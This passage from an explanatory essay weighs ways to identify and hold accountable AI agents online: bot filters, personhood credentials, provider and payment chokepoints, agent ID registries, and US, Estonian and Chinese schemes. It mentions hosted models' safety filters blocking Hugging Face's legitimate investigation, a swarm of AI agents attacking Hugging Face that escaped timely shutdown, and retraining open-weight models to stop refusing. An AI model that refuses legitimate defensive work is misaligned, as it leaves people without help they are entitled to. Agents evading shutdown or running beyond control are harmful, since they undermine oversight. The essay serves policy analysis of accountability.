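This was still a fairly easy case because the operator was a large company that kept records, investigated itself and came forward. Alabama's attorney general could so send it a subpoena, as Sabin reports. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on servers rented under a false name, no company would have held the other half of the evidence.

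### Treating every unidentified visitor as a suspect

A website can instead assume that an unidentified visitor is an unwanted agent until the visitor proves otherwise. But people don't carry marks either, so the website has to guess whom to challenge.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of human visits. If a site gets 1,000,000 human visits, each from a different person, 5,000 people have to prove that they are human. Suppose the site also gets 3,300 visits from agents, which is roughly the ratio that Packer found after removing other bots, and the filter catches 90% of them. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

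| Human visits wrongly flagged | People challenged | Agents caught | People as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,970 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2,970 | 63% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 2,970 | 87% |

If agent traffic grew tenfold, people would make up 14% of the flagged visitors in the middle row. The filter would look much more accurate, but 5,000 people would still face a challenge. As agents get better at browsing the way people do, a filter also has to flag more people to catch the same share of agents.

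The errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone who uses a VPN, an unusual browser or a screen reader may have to prove they are human on every visit, while others never have to. Hadfield and colleagues list this friction as one of the drawbacks of identity systems for agents.

The challenge also has to be something that agents fail, which rules out CAPTCHAs. Requiring a login, a phone number or a payment card works better, but each can reveal who the visitor is, so honest people can lose their privacy because other people's agents don't identify themselves.

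### Personhood credentials

Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a more private way to pass such a challenge in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). The credential shows that its holder is a real person and nothing else. It has two defining properties:

- An issuer gives each person at most one.
- The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link these pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer combine their records.

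The issuer has to check people in a way that software can't imitate remotely, such as by meeting them in person. The cryptography is similar to that of the anonymous credentials described earlier, but the holder keeps the same pseudonym at any one website. A website that bans an abuser can therefore keep her out, because she can't get a second credential and return under a new pseudonym.

A mistaken ban is just as hard to escape as a deserved one. Some people may also be unable or unwilling to get a credential in the first place, because they have no identity papers, can't travel to an enrolment office or don't want to give a fingerprint. A government that is the only issuer can refuse credentials to its critics, who lose much of the internet if most websites require one. Several independent issuers would reduce this danger, but one person could then collect a credential from each. A website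 that accepted credentials from five issuers would have to allow for up to five accounts per person.

A violent partner or an employer could also force someone to hand over her credential, and the website would not detect the coercion.

The best-known system in use is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. It launched in 2023, before Adler and colleagues' paper. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises so the system can check that they have not enrolled before. World reported about 12 million verified people when it opened in the United States in May 2025. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting iris data in 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority banned it from paying people for scans, because someone who needs the money may not be able to consent freely.

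A personhood credential proves that a person obtained it, not that a person is using it now. If a diner lends hers to her agent, the restaurant learns that a person is behind the visit but not that an AI is making it. Adler and colleagues see this as a useful feature, because an agent could show that it acts for a real person without naming her. World released AgentKit, a tool for this purpose, in March 2026. All the diner's agents would share one pseudonym at the restaurant, so a limit of three unpaid bookings would apply to all of them combined.

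Renting identities is harder to stop. Someone who wants 1,000 of them has to recruit 1,000 people, which would cost £20,000 at £20 each. That would deter a prankster but not a ticket tout who expects to make £100,000.

### Acting through companies that agents depend on

Blocking copies of an agent one at a time rarely works for long. Hugging Face faced "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", or temporary computing environments, so blocking one would not have stopped the others. OpenAI could stop the agents at their source once it knew they were its own. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it later found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

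Other companies also control something that many agents need:

| Company | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Cut off a customer, or stop a model everywhere | Open-weight models and abuse it fails to notice |
| Payment firm | Refuse payments and freeze accounts | Agents that never pay, and cryptocurrency |
| Phone carrier | Trace calls and refuse to connect them | Calls through apps, and carriers abroad that don't cooperate |
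| Hosting company | Switch off a server and name the customer | Agents on home computers or hijacked accounts |

AI providers can act against more agents than anyone else can. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act against most of them. But OpenAI missed warnings about agents running on its own systems. According to Fox Business, people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for staff to monitor everything. A provider will probably find it harder still to judge what millions of customers' agents are doing.

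Providers also block people who have good reasons for their requests. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the hosted models' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that Hugging Face could run itself. Banning open-weight models would make more agents depend on providers, but it would also have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate.

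Payment firms already know who their customers are, so an agent that pays with its principal's card is fairly easy to trace. Hadfield and colleagues propose limiting the kinds of transactions agents can make and setting up procedures to freeze accounts linked to rogue agents. They warn that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrency, where payments are hard to reverse and users don't have to give a name. They suggest training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has authorised it, but someone with an open-weight model could train it to stop refusing. Payment controls also don't affect agents that only browse, which is still all that most agents do.

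Phone carriers have the best record of dealing with unidentified agents. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls with a false caller ID, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators traced the calls from carrier to carrier back to Lingo Telecom, which had vouched for the number. Lingo paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, which also fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. This took no watermark or agent ID, because carriers keep records of the calls they pass on and a regulator can punish them for connecting fraudulent ones. The web has no comparable chain of companies that vouch for each visitor.

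Hosting companies can switch off a server, but the customer may be innocent. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents used an application run by a customer of the cloud service Modal. Modal could have identified that customer, who was another victim of the attack.

Mistakes by these companies can do more damage than a website's mistakes. A diner whose agent can't get into one restaurant's website can book somewhere else. If her bank or AI provider wrongly closes her account, she loses access to many services at once, so she needs to know the reason and have a quick way to appeal.

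## Can a visible mark and a restricted lookup be combined?

The two can in principle be combined. An agent can show each counterparty a different pseudonym while a registry keeps the principal's name and releases it only under set conditions, much as a vehicle register does with owners' names. But this system protects privacy only as well as the registry does, and it can trace only registered principals.

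### What an ID for an agent contains

Chan and colleagues define an ID as an identifier plus attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. They suggest a two-part format, such as "BookingAgent:48213", where the first part names the system and the second the instance. Attributes are facts that could help someone decide how to deal with the instance or investigate it later. They tentatively suggest that providers include or link to three:

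- a system card, which describes the system and how it performed in tests
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of any instances that created this one, and of any that it has created

Different readers could see different parts of an ID. For example, only government authorities might be able to see who the user is.

Users gain little from giving their agents IDs, so others would have to create the demand. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an agent makes a large payment. Websites could limit how many requests an agent without an ID can send. Software could warn people about agents without IDs, as browsers warn about unencrypted websites. Chan and colleagues want this pressure mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and think agents without IDs should still be able to use services.

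IDs could also help a provider notice that an agent is malfunctioning. Suppose an agent that recommends films and clothes starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block it, but it can then move on to another. If the forums all report the same ID, the provider can see that one agent is behind the complaints and shut it down. This works only if the agent shows the same ID everywhere, which also lets the forums track its user.

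Chan and colleagues admit several other limits:

- People may ignore an ID or misunderstand what it tells them.
- Attributes can be out of date. By April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.
- Someone who runs their own agent has no provider to issue an ID. An automated service could help, like the one that issues free security certificates to websites.
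- Companies might add information about users that correlates with fraud, then refuse some people unfairly.
- Agents with IDs may come to deal mostly with each other, which would leave users little choice but to accept one.

### The design from the August 2026 workshop

Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and industry met in August 2026 to discuss infrastructure for AI agents. The ID system they designed, which Hadfield and colleagues describe, has five parts:

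- **Registration.** The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a principal. The principal can be a person or a company.
- **Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers (PPIDs).** "Pairwise" normally means that the agent has a separate identifier for each party it deals with, like the separate signing keys described earlier.
- **An agent profile.** Besides the provider, the principal and the agent's authorisation, this lists the models the agent uses and how they performed in evaluations. It can also include the agent's purpose.
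- **Tiered checks.** A counterparty can ignore the agent's identity, confirm that its PPID exists, or ask for particular items in the profile.
- **Escrow.** A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data and disclose it, after due process of law, if the agent has caused harm.

Agents would have to provide more information for riskier activities, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body.

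Their account doesn't make clear how easily a counterparty could get a name. It says counterparties can trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", but also that escrow opens only after due process. If any counterparty could get a name by asking, the registry would repeat the mistake of the American motor vehicle departments that sold drivers' addresses. The design protects privacy only if due process applies to every request for a name.

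Pairwise identifiers also make it harder to spot a malfunctioning agent. The forums in the earlier example would each report a different PPID, so only the registry could tell that the complaints were about the same agent.

### One purchase, from the first check to a name

Suppose a small importer tells its agent to have the 20-page summary of a report translated. The agent misunderstands and orders a translation of all 200 pages for £1,800. With a registry like the workshop's, the purchase might go like this:

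1. The importer proves its identity to the registry and authorises its agent to spend up to £2,000. The agent gets a PPID for use with one translator, "K4T9".
2. The agent asks the translator for a price. She doesn't check its identity, since a quote costs her nothing.
3. The agent places the order and signs it with a key tied to K4T9. The translator's software asks the registry whether K4T9 is valid and how much it may spend. The registry confirms the £2,000 limit but does not name the importer.
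4. The translator delivers the work and sends an invoice. Nobody pays, and the agent has stopped running.
5. She takes the signed order and the invoice to court, and the court orders the escrow holder to disclose the principal behind K4T9.
6. The escrow holder gives her the importer's name, but nothing about its other purchases.

The translator now knows whom to sue, but she doesn't know whether she will win. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds the same gap in the AI AGENT Act, a US bill that would create a register of agent providers. In the firm's example, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York", and the agent makes a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The bill does not specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear the loss.

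The agent's profile would help the translator's case, because the order was within the limit the importer had set. If the agent had ordered £2,400 of work, the translator would have had a warning before she started. The importer's best argument would be that someone had hijacked the agent, but the importer could have reduced that risk by setting a lower limit.

A restaurant is unlikely to go to court over a loss as small as a £50 deposit. The registry could instead forward the restaurant's complaint to the principal without disclosing the principal's name, and suspend the PPID if the principal did not reply.

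The checks also create a privacy problem, because in step 3 the registry learns that the importer's agent is dealing with this translator. If every counterparty asks, the registry collects a list of everyone each principal deals with, which is the history that PPIDs are meant to hide from websites. The agent could avoid this by carrying a signed credential stating its limit, which the translator could check without contacting the registry. Group signatures, described earlier, would still let an authority recover the name later.

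### Copied, merged and short-lived agents

An ID system for agents has to decide when a changed or copied agent needs a new ID. Chan and colleagues suggest these rules:

| What happens | Which ID the agent gets |
|---|---|
| A user reopens a saved chat | The same ID, because past incidents and instructions still matter |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | A separate ID for each branch, both linked to the original |
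| A user combines several instances into one system | A new ID linked to the IDs of its parts |
| A user fine-tunes a system (trains it further) | A new system identifier linked to the old one |

The provider can apply these rules only to changes it can see. A user can break the link between two instances by pasting an old conversation into a new chat, or combine the answers of two instances on their own computer.

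Registering every copy would also be impractical. An agent might split into 1,000 copies that each compare prices for 20 milliseconds, and all of them would finish before a registry had processed the first application. The design under discussion in Estonia avoids this by registering the principal's side once. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal account of the plan, describes a single machine identity that is linked to a person and covers all of that person's agents. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka's point that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on the same day.

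One identity for each principal would often be enough to establish responsibility. According to an investigation that Davis Wright Tremaine cites, about 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If each had its own ID, all 700 IDs would have led to OpenAI. An investigator who wanted to know which copy went wrong would still need OpenAI's logs. A shared identity also makes it harder to shut out one faulty agent, because cancelling the identity stops all of the principal's agents. The register would therefore need a way to withdraw one agent's authority without cancelling the shared identity.

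Merged agents are harder, because they may have more than one principal. If two companies combine their purchasing agents and the merged agent fails to pay, links to the original agents identify both companies but don't show how much each owes. A registry could refuse to register a merged agent until one principal accepts responsibility for it.

Agents that work together cause a similar problem even when they don't merge. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), the law professor Ellen Goodman warns that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. A public draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would partly address this. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent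 would have the same duties as the first. Records of these permissions would show who authorised each step, but not which agent made the mistake.

### Shell companies, stolen registers and foreign courts

A registry can work as intended and still release a name that is of no use. If the importer is a shell company with no assets, the translator may win in court and never be paid. The workshop's profile would name the "ultimate legal person" behind an agent, but a company is a legal person too, so the registry would also have to find out who controls it. Hadfield and colleagues raise a related worry that if agents were made legal persons, people could avoid liability by shifting it to them. Argentina's Congress is considering companies that humans own but only agents operate, and Delaware has introduced a similar proposal.

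A registry could require a deposit or insurance before a company's agent buys on credit. Lawmakers could also make providers liable. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley called for a law that would hold technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Victims could then seek compensation from a company that can probably afford to pay, but a law about attacks might not cover an unpaid invoice. It would also be hard to apply to someone who runs an open-weight model under a false name.

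A break-in at the registry could expose every principal at once. A thief who also had old website logs could work out whose agent had asked the clinic about a test. The risk would be smaller if one organisation held the PPIDs and another the names, because the thief would have to break into both. The registry could also delete links once the deadline for legal claims had passed.

A government can demand the same records openly, and if it controls the register, it can also exclude people. Goodman points out that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. The AI AGENT Act would put the FTC in charge of registration, and that plan may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is. A president who disliked a provider could press the FTC to remove it from the register, and large platforms could then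 refuse all of the provider's agents. Competing private registries would make this harder, but scammers would choose whichever one checked identities least carefully.

If the importer had registered abroad, the registry might ignore an order from the translator's court, and pursuing the case there could cost more than £1,800. The translator could ask customers with foreign registrations to pay in advance. However, a registry that obeyed every foreign order could give a dissident's name to the government she criticises. Extradition treaties commonly require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and registries could apply a similar test before releasing a name.

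### Registers in the United States, Estonia and China

The three best-known government schemes differ greatly from one another, and none of them yet matches the workshop's design:

| | United States | Estonia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | Providers of agents | People and organisations that use agents | Individual humanoid robots |
| Who runs it | The FTC | The state, probably in a separate register | A committee under the industry ministry |
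| Who must register | Providers, before their agents can use special interfaces on large platforms | Possibly nobody; people would request a code | Every two-legged humanoid robot made in China gets a code before leaving the factory |
| What is public | The draft does not open the register itself to the public | Not settled | The code's format; access to the records is unclear |
| Status | A bill in a Senate committee | Planned, with no start date | More than 28,000 robots have codes |

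#### The United States

The AI AGENT Act would let people use an agent of their choice on any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, describes a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents", but the draft would register providers rather than agents. Providers might be able to register by attesting to their own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. A newly registered provider may therefore not have passed any outside check.

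The draft does not include a way to look up an agent's principal. It would require agents to keep records of what they do, but it gives only the user a specific right to see those records. The missing lookup matters less on a large platform than in the translator's case, because the agent manages the user's own account and the platform already knows whose account it is.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Like the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

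#### Estonia

Estonia announced its "AI ID codes" on 17 June 2026. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), users could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or spending up to a set amount. At present, people may have to give an assistant the same access they have themselves.

Five days later, a government spokesman said much work remained before Estonia could issue the first code (ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026)). A related €1 million project runs until April 2028 and covers how public services will check an agent's authority. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* explains that permission to retrieve information should not automatically include permission to act on it.

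Ilves expects the new codes to have the same format as Estonians' personal codes but to begin with 9. A personal code is not secret, and state registers, banks and pharmacies all file a person's records under it. If an agent showed a permanent code like this everywhere, any two services could match its visits. This would hardly matter for tax returns, since the tax office has to know who is filing. For shopping or health questions, PPIDs would protect people much better.

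#### China

China's code has 29 digits: two for the country, four for the manufacturer, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot. According to Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*, the system follows each robot from production to recycling. According to an analysis quoted there, the system can also collect maintenance records and live data such as battery status. A home robot could therefore send information about its owner's life to a state-run system.

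The code resembles a car's chassis number more than a PPID. It identifies a machine permanently and doesn't contain the owner's name. That suits a robot but would not work for software, which can be copied in a second. Biometric Update also doubts that other countries would adopt a scheme that gives the Chinese state continuous access to robots' data.

### Should personal agents be exempt?

Some critics of agent IDs think the law should require them only for businesses and governments, not individuals. A personal agent may know its user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships, and an organisation that certified the agent as safe might need to see its instructions and stored information. They doubt that legal safeguards would help people whose governments ignore the courts. They also argue that institutions should have to identify themselves because they already have much more power than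 individuals.

Part of this objection applies to certification more than to identification. Chan and colleagues describe a case where an auditor reads an agent's whole interaction history to check that nobody has hijacked it, and acknowledge that this threatens privacy. They suggest the auditor could instead test how the agent behaves. The registry in the translator's case needed to record only who the importer was and how much its agent could spend. But even a minimal register would show a hostile government which people have agents, and perhaps which websites those agents use.

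*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, takes the opposite view. It argues that rules for agents are unreliable unless actions can be linked to identifiable actors, because otherwise nobody can assign responsibility or challenge a decision. An exemption would also be easy to abuse, since a scammer could describe his agent as personal and the person he called could not check. Personhood credentials could show that a real person was behind the agent, but not that the person was honest.

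Exempting low-risk activities would work better than exempting personal agents as a group. An agent that reads menus or compares prices does little harm, whoever it works for, so it needs no ID. An agent that orders £1,800 of work on credit can hurt the seller just as much if it works for a private person. Chan and colleagues take a similar approach and would ask for IDs mainly for large payments and contact with people. The exemption would fail if websites started demanding IDs for ordinary browsing as well.

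The AI AGENT Act nearly reverses the exemption. The draft from Senator Mark Warner's office counts a person who runs an agent only for their own use as a provider, who would have to register with the FTC to use the large platforms' interfaces. A customer of a big AI company would not have to, because the company registers instead. People who run their own agents to keep their data private would therefore be the only individual users on a federal register. They might be able to avoid registering by having the agent control their browser, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes the bill does not address.
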